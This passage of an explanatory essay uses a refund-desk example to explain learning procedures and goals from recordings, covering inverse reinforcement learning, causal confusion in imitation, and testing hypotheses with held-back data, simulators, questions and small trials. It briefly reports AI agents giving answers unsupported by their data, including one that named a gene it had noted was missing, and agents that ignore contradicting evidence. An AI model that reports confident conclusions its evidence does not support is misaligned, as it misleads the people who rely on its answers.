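| Line of the skill | Evidence in the recording |
|---|---|
| 1. Open the order and make sure its status is "open". | The clerk did this all ten times. |
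| 2. Check the receipt before deciding. | The clerk did this all ten times. |
| 3. Pay requests for less than 100 dollars. | The clerk paid all six. |
| 4. Pass larger requests to the supervisor, unless the supervisor has already agreed to the refund. | The clerk passed on three and paid one after the supervisor agreed. |
| 5. If the receipt is forged, refuse the refund. | There were no forged receipts and no refusals. |
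| 6. After paying, make sure the status has changed to "paid". | The status changed after all seven payments. |

Nothing in the recording supports line 5. A language model could have written it from general knowledge of shops, and the line may be right. But this shop's clerks might pass a suspicious receipt to the supervisor or ask the customer for a bank statement. If so, an agent that followed line 5 could turn away an honest customer whose receipt had faded.

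Line 5 is also hard to spot without the second column, because it is worded as confidently as the rest. Work2Skill saves a list of the files that the model inspected, but it doesn't link each line of a skill to its evidence. Under its writing policy, the model should have written something like: "The recording contains no forged receipts. If a receipt looks wrong, stop and ask." The clerk could then supply the real rule in a sentence. The clerk should also check the exception in line 4, which is based on a single refund.

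## Why one recording fits several explanations

The clerk can correct a skill only where an error is noticeable. Line 4 of the refund skill has the agent pass large requests to the supervisor. Suppose all the large requests in the recording came from new customers and all the small ones from regular customers. "Pass on large requests" and "pass on requests from new customers" then fit the recording equally well, and the model could have written either.

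Bayes' rule shows how far some data, D, should change the odds between these two rules:

P(large|D) / P(new|D) = [P(large) / P(new)] × [P(D|large) / P(D|new)].

The first bracket holds the prior odds, the odds before seeing the data. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data would be under each rule. Suppose the system starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the "large" rule over the "new" rule, and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the clerk following the true rule. (In this simplified example, the clerk only pays requests or passes them on, and the supervisor never agrees in advance.) When the clerk passes on a large request from a new customer, that action has a probability of 0.95 under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The same is true when the clerk pays a small request from a regular customer. A mistake on either kind of request has a probability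 of 0.05 under both rules, so the ratio is again 1. After ten thousand more recordings of these two kinds, the odds are still 2 to 1.

Then a regular customer asks for 150 dollars. The rules predict different responses to this request, so it can shift the odds between them, which even ten thousand requests on which they agree could not do. If the clerk passes the request on, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The odds rise to 38 to 1, and the probability of the "large" rule rises to about 97%. If the clerk pays, the odds fall to 2 to 19, and the probability drops to about 10%.

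Two other simple rules also fit the original recording:

| Rule: pass on requests that are… | Large, new customer | Small, regular customer | Large, regular customer | Small, new customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Pass on | Pay | Pass on | Pay |
| From new customers | Pass on | Pay | Pay | Pass on |
| Both | Pass on | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Either | Pass on | Pay | Pass on | Pass on |

The recording covers only the first two kinds of request, where all four rules agree. One request of each of the other two kinds would identify the rule, if the clerk follows it strictly. Finding or staging such requests is part of validation. These rules concern things that the recording shows, such as amounts and customers, but no camera can record what the clerk is trying to achieve.

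### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. A correct reward would be more useful than a cloned policy because it can still guide the system when conditions change. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on these preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

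Many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy the key issue. In the extreme case, the reward is constant. If the clerk gets zero whatever happens, every policy is optimal, including the one in the recording. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule this out.

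Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a constant reward, but the preference for a wide margin is the researcher's and provides no evidence about the clerk. The method also works badly with imperfect demonstrators, since there may be no reward that makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

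Even if the clerk's behaviour is perfect, the recording still fits less obvious explanations. Suppose that for a small request, the clerk's true reward is 2 for paying and 1 for passing it on. A second reward adds a bonus of 5 for passing a request on and a penalty of 5 when the request sits in the supervisor's tray. In the recorded shop, every request the clerk passes on goes into the tray, so the bonus and penalty cancel. In a new shop with no tray, such requests go straight to head office, so only the bonus applies.

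| Shop | Reward | Pay | Pass on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | True | 2 | 1 | Pay |
| Recorded | Second | 2 | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 | Pay |
| New | True | 2 | 1 | Pay |
| New | Second | 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Pass on |

A system that had learned the second reward would copy the clerk perfectly in the old shop and send every request to head office in the new one. Rawat and Rust give the general form. For any function h that assigns a number to each state, the reward

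r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r. Here β is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the example, β is 1, and h is 5 for a request in the tray and 0 otherwise. The equivalence depends on p, so it can fail when the shop changes.

Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with GAIL's classifier-based reward, which encoded details of how the original body moved. Fu and colleagues' own method tries to separate the goal from those details, and its reward led the ant to develop a new crawling gait. The theoretical guarantee for that separation holds only if every action has a predictable result and the reward depends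 on the state alone.

The recording does not give enough information to determine the reward. In the behavioural cloning example, with two states and three actions, the reward has six values, but the policy supplies only four independent numbers because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. Economists who study similar problems often fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of people reading a serial story, for instance, they may set the reward for giving up at zero. But at the refund desk, it is hard to think of an action whose value anybody knows beforehand. Even if the assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will fit the recording perfectly.

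Behaviour also depends on beliefs. The clerk may pass on large requests because they believe many are fraudulent, or because they dislike being blamed. Evidence that fraud is rare should change what the clerk does in the first case, but may not in the second. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs by assuming a goal. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so their choice of serve reveals what they think will work. With the clerk, both the goal and the belief are uncertain.

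### What maximum entropy and Bayesian methods fix

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackled the fact that many different patterns of behaviour agree with the same summary of a recording. Their method describes each path through a task by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. It looks for a probability distribution over paths that gives the same average features as the recording. Among all such distributions, it takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between paths. When actions have predictable results, this gives a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ the probability

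P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where θ holds the reward for each feature and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The researchers tested the method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They gave it the start and end of each of 7,403 trips held back for testing, and its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and the earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods they tried achieved between 75.3% and 77.7%.

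This success didn't require finding the drivers' true reward. Ziebart and colleagues note that matching the demonstrator's average features guarantees equal performance, whatever weights the demonstrator gives them. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so it would not cover a clerk who cared about something the researchers left out. It also applies only to the task as demonstrated. Burnwal and colleagues explain that maximum entropy resolves the ambiguity about which policy explains the demonstrations. Many rewards can still explain a single policy. If the clerk passes on 75% of large requests and pays 25%, the method infers that passing on is worth 1.10 more than paying, because exp(1.10) is about 3, the ratio of the two percentages. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 produce these proportions, and so do rewards of 101.10 and 100.

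Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. Their method starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it with Bayes' rule as the demonstrator acts. A system using it could find that two likely rewards recommend different actions in the new shop, and ask somebody before acting. But the method can't use the recording to distinguish rewards that predict the same actions, because their likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay at their prior value. Ng and Russell's margin method also relies on a prior, though an unstated one, since Rawat and Rust add that it is equivalent to taking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero values.

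More varied demonstrations can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that a learner can recover the reward from demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, up to an added constant that doesn't affect the demonstrator's preferences. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared. Recordings of the clerk in both the old shop and the new one would expose the false bonus for passing requests on. These results assume that the demonstrator pursues the reward in a known way and with a known amount of randomness. Villin and colleagues show that if the demonstrator falls short of this, their guarantees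 still hold, but with an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

### When the demonstrator may be irrational

People forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs, so a system that assumes perfect rationality may mistake a bad habit for a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a system could infer someone's reward and their kind of irrationality together. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases and turns a reward into a policy. The system observes only the policy, π, and must find a planner and reward for which p(R) = π.

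For any policy and any reward at all, some planner connects them. Here are four descriptions of the same refund clerk:

- The clerk wants to prevent fraud without annoying customers, and is fairly good at it.
- The clerk wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The clerk gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each state, and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
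- The clerk wants to encourage fraud and annoy customers, and is so perverse that they always do the opposite of what would achieve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. The second and third descriptions are among the simplest because they need little more code than the policy itself, while a realistic account of human biases needs more. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner. Recordings of the clerk in more shops may not help either, because the planner and reward can change sign together in every shop.

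Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show how badly this could turn out. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward it cannot rule out would make its shortfall at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The argument has some limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. The simplicity results therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. All four descriptions also predict the same behaviour, so a system that only has to imitate the clerk can ignore the difference. The difference matters when the system has to improve on the clerk, by correcting mistakes or finding a faster way to the same goal, because it must then identify which actions were mistakes.

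Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about the person's reward or planner that it cannot deduce from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. A shop manager could state one by confirming that the clerk is trying to prevent fraud. Later methods also need outside information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from several imperfect demonstrators, none of whom has to be close to optimal. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps the rest, but somebody has to specify how far from optimal each demonstrator is.

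### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A system that copies actions without inferring goals still has to decide which parts of the situation the actions depend on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images of the road and dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It fits the recordings well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well despite having less information, because it has to look for pedestrians.

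A made-up example shows why training would favour the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes five times, for 20 frames each. The light comes on one frame after braking starts and goes off one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it is right in 990 of the 1,000 frames. A policy that looks for pedestrians and misjudges 3% of frames would get only 970 right. On the road, though, the first policy would never start to brake, because nothing else would turn on the light. The order of events doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light was already on in 19 of every 20 braking frames, so it would count as a candidate under AERA's rule that causes come first.

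De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One learner also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared as a number in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. The other received either noise in its place or the original screen. Both predicted the demonstrator's actions almost perfectly in recordings held back from training. But the learner with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the held-back actions better but played worse.

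They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of where the car had been. In the table, perplexity measures errors in predicting the demonstrator, so lower is better.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
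| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts have wide margins of error, but the policy that better predicted the driver's actions covered only about half the distance. The wrong policy can score higher in validation on held-back recordings because the misleading cue is in those recordings too.

Each feature of a situation may or may not influence the demonstrator, so n features give 2ⁿ possible explanations. De Haan and colleagues summarised each Pong screen with 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion. They found good policies among these by letting candidates play the game, which is a form of intervention.

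*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes these tests as somewhat artificial because the cue was added on purpose, and it studies a version of the problem that arises by itself. A learner that sees several past moments can often work out the demonstrator's last action and repeat it. A clone of a clerk who handles similar requests in batches could learn to do the same. If nine in ten of the clerk's actions match the one before, the clone could be right 90% of the time without using the receipt, but once it began to act, it would be repeating its own choices.

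*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes related problems in recent robots. Background objects mislead some policies, others tie their actions to the camera's position and ignore their instructions, and some models barely respond when the wording of an instruction changes. The paper also describes a shortcut in which part of a network can reproduce its target exactly by copying its input. Because this shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly, no amount of data removes it. The paper reports that each of these problems has so far needed either its own fix or the expensive general remedy of asking the expert during practice, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

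Researchers disagree about why these failures happen. Some attribute them to distribution shift, which the learner's own actions make worse, and deny that confusion about causes is the problem. Both explanations can apply in the braking example. The policy relies on the wrong cue, but this does no harm until the policy controls the car and the light stops coming on. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* calls this whole family of failures a "standing hazard", whichever name is used for it.

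### When the demonstrator knows more than the recording shows

Two other papers, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), describe the brake light in terms of a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also leads to the light coming on. A learner with a clear view of the road could at least discover the hazard, but sometimes the recording doesn't contain the cause at all.

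Suppose the pattern in the original refund recording holds over 100 large requests. The supervisor agrees aloud to 25, which the clerk pays, and the clerk passes on the other 75. Without sound, a cloned policy can't tell the two groups apart, so it pays any large request with a probability of 0.25.

| | Clone pays | Clone passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor had agreed (25) | About 6 | About 19 |
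| Supervisor had not agreed (75) | About 19 | About 56 |

The clone pays the right number of large requests, but nobody approved about 19 of the 25 it pays. It matches the clerk in about 62 cases out of 100. If it always took the more common action, which is not to pay, it would match the clerk in 75 cases but would never pay a large request that the supervisor had already approved. More silent recordings would only make the estimate of 0.25 more precise.

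The clerk in this example follows a strict rule, but looks inconsistent to anyone who can't hear the supervisor. Economists build this into their models. Rawat and Rust explain that these models give each person information that the observer lacks, so a person who always makes the best choice appears to choose at random. Under standard assumptions, the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ),

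where Q(s,a) is the value of the action as far as the observer can tell, and σ is the scale of the hidden part. Maximum-entropy methods use the same formula but treat the randomness as something the demonstrator prefers. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning treats it as error. For a single decision like this one, all three interpretations give the same probabilities, so the recording can't show which is right.

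The choice of explanation still affects what the system should do. If the clerk makes mistakes, the system should remove the randomness and pass on every large request. If the clerk has private information, passing on every large request would be wrong, and the shop should add a microphone. The economists' formula also assumes that the hidden information is unrelated from one decision to the next, which would be false if a supervisor were in a generous mood all afternoon.

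### Identical recordings from different worlds

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues from ambiguities of this kind that a lack of theory is holding back general AI more than a lack of data. He also disputes the idea that models trained on more and more data converge on one shared representation of reality. His main formal point is the standard result in the study of causes that situations with different causes can produce exactly the same observations and still respond differently to an intervention.

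The example of the second till shows how this works. Suppose a system watches the shop for 100 half-hours. In 50 of them the second till is open and the supervisor approves refunds quickly, and in the other 50 the till is closed and approval is slow. The system sees only whether the till is open and how fast approval is. At least three worlds would produce this record:

| What causes what | Quick approval when the till is open in the recording | Quick approval if somebody opens the till at random times |
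|---|---|---|
| The open till leads to quick approval | 100% | 100% |
| Quick approval leads the supervisor to open the till | 100% | 50% |
| A long queue leads to both | 100% | 50% |

Statisticians write the last column as P(quick|do(open)), where "do" means somebody sets the till's state regardless of what would normally determine it. Any method that uses only the recorded frequencies receives the same input in all three worlds, so it must give the same answer in each and be wrong in at least one. Using a larger network or recording a million more half-hours wouldn't fix this.

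The proof is sound, but Thomas limits it to purely observational data without additional causal assumptions. Recordings of people at work often provide more than that, such as the order of events in a video. If the till always opens before the supervisor starts approving refunds quickly, the second world becomes much less plausible, although the queue could still cause both.

Varied recordings can help separate the effect of the queue from that of the open till. Suppose another branch opens its second till at noon every day, regardless of the queue. If approval there is no faster after noon, the open till probably isn't the cause. The system can learn this from recordings alone, but it must assume that supervisors in the two branches respond in the same way, and that the manager didn't choose noon because queues are usually longest then. The results on inverse reinforcement learning in two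 environments need a similar assumption, that the demonstrator has the same reward in both. Recordings from 500 branches wouldn't help separate the two causes if every branch opened the till when the queue was long.

Recordings may also include other people's experiments. If a manager tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the second till, and writes down how quickly the supervisor approves refunds, a recording of the trial contains the results of an intervention. The watching system can use these results as well as the manager can if it knows about the coin, which it could learn from what the manager says. Skilled workers also often run smaller experiments, such as restarting a frozen card reader or holding a doubtful receipt up to the light. So a system may still be able to learn about causes by watching, but Thomas's result shows that it needs suitable variation or some knowledge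 of how the variation arose, and that more of the same recordings can't replace either.

People tend to test what they doubt, not what everybody in the shop takes for granted, so their experiments leave gaps. These experiments also mostly reveal how the shop works. When the clerk restarts the card reader, the system learns about card readers, but not why the clerk passes on some requests. To learn that, it needs something to change what the clerk sees or knows, which accidents occasionally do. Suppose the customer database fails for a morning, so the clerk can't tell who is new. If the clerk still pays small requests and passes on large ones, that morning's recording is strong evidence that the clerk decides by the size of the request rather than by whether the customer is new.

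## Testing a hypothesis before acting on it

The shop can find out how the clerk decides without waiting for its customer database to fail. The system can test its hypothesis on recordings it hasn't used yet, rerun the clerk's steps in a copy of the software, ask the clerk, or make a small change at the desk and see what happens. Each test interferes with the work more than the one before.

### Predicting recordings held back from learning

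Checking predictions against held-back recordings is the least intrusive test, and it exposes rules that fit only by coincidence. If the clerk happened to pay several refunds just after noon, a rule based on the time of day might fit the original recording but would soon fail on others.

Suppose a hypothesis makes no errors on n independent requests. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

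p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Requests with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut 3/n is accurate above about 30 requests. Even 300 requests without an error are consistent with an error rate of 1%, which would mean two wrong decisions a day at a desk that handles 200 requests daily.

The formula also assumes that every request is a separate chance to catch an error. Requests from one afternoon share a supervisor and a queue, so a hypothesis that is right about one of them is likely to be right about the rest. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

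n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of requests per afternoon and ρ measures how strongly errors on the same afternoon go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 300 requests from ten afternoons and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample is 77 and the bound rises to about 4%. If ρ is 1, the 300 requests count as only ten, and the bound is 26%.

A clean record is weak evidence about kinds of request that rarely appear in it. If only three of the 300 are large requests from regular customers, the bound on the error rate for those is 63%, and they are among the few that can distinguish the "large" rule from the "new customer" rule. Testing many hypotheses on the same recordings also lets some wrong ones pass by luck. A hypothesis with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 requests, so about 50 out of 1,000 such hypotheses would pass. A system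 that generates many hypotheses needs a second set of recordings to check the ones that pass.

Testing on held-back recordings can't expose a misleading cue that is present in all of them, like the brake light. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. For any answer an agent gives, two agents could behave identically on the original data even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. The tester has to alter the data to tell them apart.

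One test used questions about biological datasets, with the relevant evidence removed in one version and reversed in another. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data. Only 41% of the time did they answer correctly and respond properly to both changes. One agent had to name the gene that marks a certain type of cell. It noticed that the gene was missing from the dataset but named it anyway, as "the only option left".

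A shop could edit a held-back recording so that a 40-dollar request becomes a 400-dollar one. If the system's prediction stays the same, the system is ignoring the amount. The edit can't show what the clerk would have done, because the clerk never saw a 400-dollar request.

### Rerunning the task in a simulator

A simulator lets the system find out what each step does without real-world risk. *Learning Domain Knowledge for Teaching Procedural Skills* (Angros, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes Diligent, a program that learned to operate simulated ship engines. After an instructor demonstrates a procedure, Diligent repeats it several times, leaving out a different step each time.

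In the simplest example, the instructor shuts valves 1, 2 and 3. Diligent hypothesizes from the order that each valve has to be shut before the next one will close. It resets the simulator and repeats the task without shutting valve 1, and the other two valves still close. It resets the simulator again and skips valve 2, and valve 3 still closes. Diligent therefore concludes that the order doesn't matter.

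For each step, Diligent keeps a long list of everything that was true when the instructor took it, and a short list of conditions known to be necessary. If the step works when a condition on the long list is false, Diligent crosses that condition off. A failure can add a condition to the short list. Diligent's working guess at the necessary conditions includes everything on the short list and nothing outside the long list. After the valve experiments, the short list was still empty and the long list still held many irrelevant conditions, but the guess was correct.

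Fifteen computer science students then used the system to write two maintenance procedures. One group had demonstrations and experiments, another had only demonstrations, and a third specified everything by hand. All three groups could edit the result. The table gives the average number of changes each student made and the average number of mistakes left at the end.

| Method | Changes, complex procedure | Mistakes, complex procedure | Changes, simpler procedure | Mistakes, simpler procedure |
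|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and experiments | 10 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| Demonstration only | 35 | 35 | 17 | 16 |
| By hand | 38 | 53 | 26 | 18 |

Experiments helped a great deal with the complex procedure but hardly reduced mistakes in the simpler one. Each group had only four to six students, so the exact differences mean little. Demonstrations alone tended to produce unnecessary conditions, which the students found easier to spot than missing ones.

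Leaving out one step at a time can miss steps that matter. If either of two steps is enough to make a third one work, removing just one changes nothing, so Diligent would wrongly treat both as irrelevant.

The refund desk shows a more serious problem. The clerk checks the receipt to learn something, and the check has no effect on the software. If the system leaves the check out, the copy of the software still pays the refund, which makes the check look unnecessary. Diligent can keep such steps by treating looking as one of the task's goals, but the experiments don't show why looking matters. Angros and colleagues decided against using the method for medical diagnosis partly because doctors take many steps to learn about the patient.

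A copy of the software also has no customers or supervisor. A language model can play these parts, but it tends to be too helpful. In the customer-service tests in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered information and put up with mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. A simulator is therefore a good way to find mistakes about the software but not mistakes about people.

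### Asking the demonstrator

Asking the clerk can correct rules about cases missing from the recordings, such as the rule on forged receipts in line 5 of the refund skill. It is less useful for habits the clerk hasn't noticed, and it can't expose a false belief that the clerk shares.

The system also has to know what to ask. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave AI agents 43 planning tasks in which an "operator" knew some facts that the agents didn't. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and Vehicle 2 by 10:40. The two deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. The operator answers only questions about specific things, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

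Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, worked with a simulated operator based on 79 sessions with real people. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of similar facts that didn't matter. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks. When the models had all the facts from the start, their first plans were unworkable in 5 to 28% of tasks. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. In one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

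People who notice a mistake don't always supply the fact needed to correct it. After a wrong plan, the human operators left that fact out of 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. So if the clerk reads a draft skill and says "not quite", the system needs to ask about particular lines.

### Small trials that can be undone

The clerk may wrongly believe that opening the second till speeds up approval. The system could not then discover the mistake from the recordings or by asking the clerk, but it could by running a trial. With the supervisor's permission, it could toss a coin at various times over several days and open the till whenever the coin lands heads. One slow approval with the till open would refute the clerk's belief. If a long queue were the real cause, only half of approvals would be quick, so the chance of five quick ones in a row would be only 3%.

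The 2013 version of AERA could not start tests of this kind. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), in *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, extended it to form a new hypothesis by analogy when a goal requires one, and then try it out. They taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a small cube with a narrow grip and a large cube with a wide one, then gave it a large sphere. AERA's model of the wide grip applied only to large cubes. AERA compared the model's conditions with the new situation, dropped the one that didn't match (the shape) and kept the size. The new model's starting confidence was

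(share of conditions that match) × (confidence of the original model).

Three of the four conditions matched, so the new model started with a confidence of 0.75. The grasp worked, which raised the model's confidence, and AERA later used the same model to pick up a large cylinder.

*Autonomous Causal Generalization* (Sheikhlar, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which AERA's first guess was wrong. The arm had learned to line up its hand with a small grey block before grasping it, and to grasp a sphere without turning. It then had to pick up a large blue block. Grasping directly, as with the sphere, matched seven of eight conditions, for a confidence of 0.875. Turning first matched six, for a confidence of 0.75. AERA tried the direct grasp and failed. It recorded that a direct grasp doesn't work on a block when the hand is out of line, then tried turning first, which succeeded. With the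 next block, it turned its hand first.

The confidence score was misleading because it counted matching features, and the only feature that mattered, shape, didn't match. AERA's original formula gave an untested model a reliability of zero, so the new method acts on untested ideas much sooner. That is fine in a simulator, where dropping a block does no harm. At the refund desk, the same rule could lead the system to pay out money based on a resemblance. AERA also chooses the plan that seems best for reaching its goal, which may not be the most informative one. When a direct grasp worked on a cylinder in the second experiment, AERA didn't need to try the alternative to reach its goal.

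Holding each payment for an hour would make trials at the desk more reversible, because the supervisor could cancel the payment in that time. The supervisor could catch mistakes that are recognisable within the hour, but not fraud that takes weeks to discover. Some effects also can't be undone, since an honest customer whom the system refuses may never come back.

People also learn more from tests they choose themselves. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults placed objects on a machine to find out which ones switched it on, and another 102 watched the same tests. When the machine needed a combination of objects, 69% of those who ran the tests identified the right ones, compared with 45% of those who only watched. A third group chose tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. GPT-5, running its own tests, identified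 both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 combination trials, compared with 34 of 51 adults. The weakest model did so in only 1 of 24.

### Choosing the most useful test

Every question or trial takes up somebody's time, so the system should choose tests on which its hypotheses disagree. Samiei and colleagues measure what a test reveals, in bits, as

information gained = log₂(N_before / N_after),

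where N is the number of hypotheses that still fit the evidence. Four rules fitted the refund recording, under which the clerk passes on requests that are large, from new customers, both, or either. Asking about a large request from a new customer gains log₂(4/4), or 0 bits, because all four rules give the same answer. Asking about a large request from a regular customer leaves two rules whatever the answer is, so it gains 1 bit.

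The rules may not be equally likely. For example, the system might give "large" a probability of 0.50, "new" 0.25, "both" 0.20 and "either" 0.05. The expected information gain of a test is the system's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the result.

| Question about | Chance that the answer is "pass it on" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A large request from a new customer | 1.00 | 0 bits |
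| A large request from a regular customer | 0.55 | 0.99 bits |
| A small request from a new customer | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |

If the clerk follows the rule strictly, the best question is the one whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely. If the clerk occasionally makes mistakes, the system learns less from each answer. With the earlier odds of 2 to 1 between "large" and "new", and a clerk who follows the true rule 95% of the time, seeing the clerk handle a large request from a regular customer would remove, on average, 0.65 of the system's 0.92 bits of uncertainty.

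Information that separates two rules is useful only if it affects what the system should do. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by the loss that the safest plan could still suffer without it:

regret = min over plans (max over possible answers (loss)).

Suppose that passing a request to the supervisor when the clerk would have paid it wastes 2 dollars of the supervisor's time, while paying a request the clerk would have passed on risks 150 dollars. If the system doesn't ask, its safest plan is to pass the request on, which costs at most 2 dollars, so the answer is worth at most 2 dollars per request. The regret is zero when the same plan is best whatever the answer. For example, if the shop served only regular customers, the system could skip the question about new customers, even though the answer would eliminate some of the rules.

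AI models are often better at listing rival hypotheses than at designing tests to separate them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten AI agents five experiments each to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a simulated chemical reaction. In one comparison, two agents narrowed the list to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, because only one of those mechanisms would then make the reaction slow down or stall. The other proposed adding some of the final product, which had little to do with the difference it was trying to test.

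Three of the ten agents, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat a method that spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions. Telling agents to compare their hypotheses step by step made their predictions sharper but did not clearly improve their accuracy at finding the mechanism. The best performer was a program that simulated possible experiments under every mechanism and chose the experiment with the highest estimated information gain. The clerk's possible rules at the refund desk are simple enough that a language model could propose them and a program could choose tests in the same way.

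The system must then act on the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule exactly and stay consistent over more than ten observations, but an agent that can do this may still use evidence poorly in a longer task. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs of AI research agents and found that they ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. It would be safer for a separate program to compare the system's predictions with the results and block the takeover if the predictions fail.

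### Learning to experiment by watching

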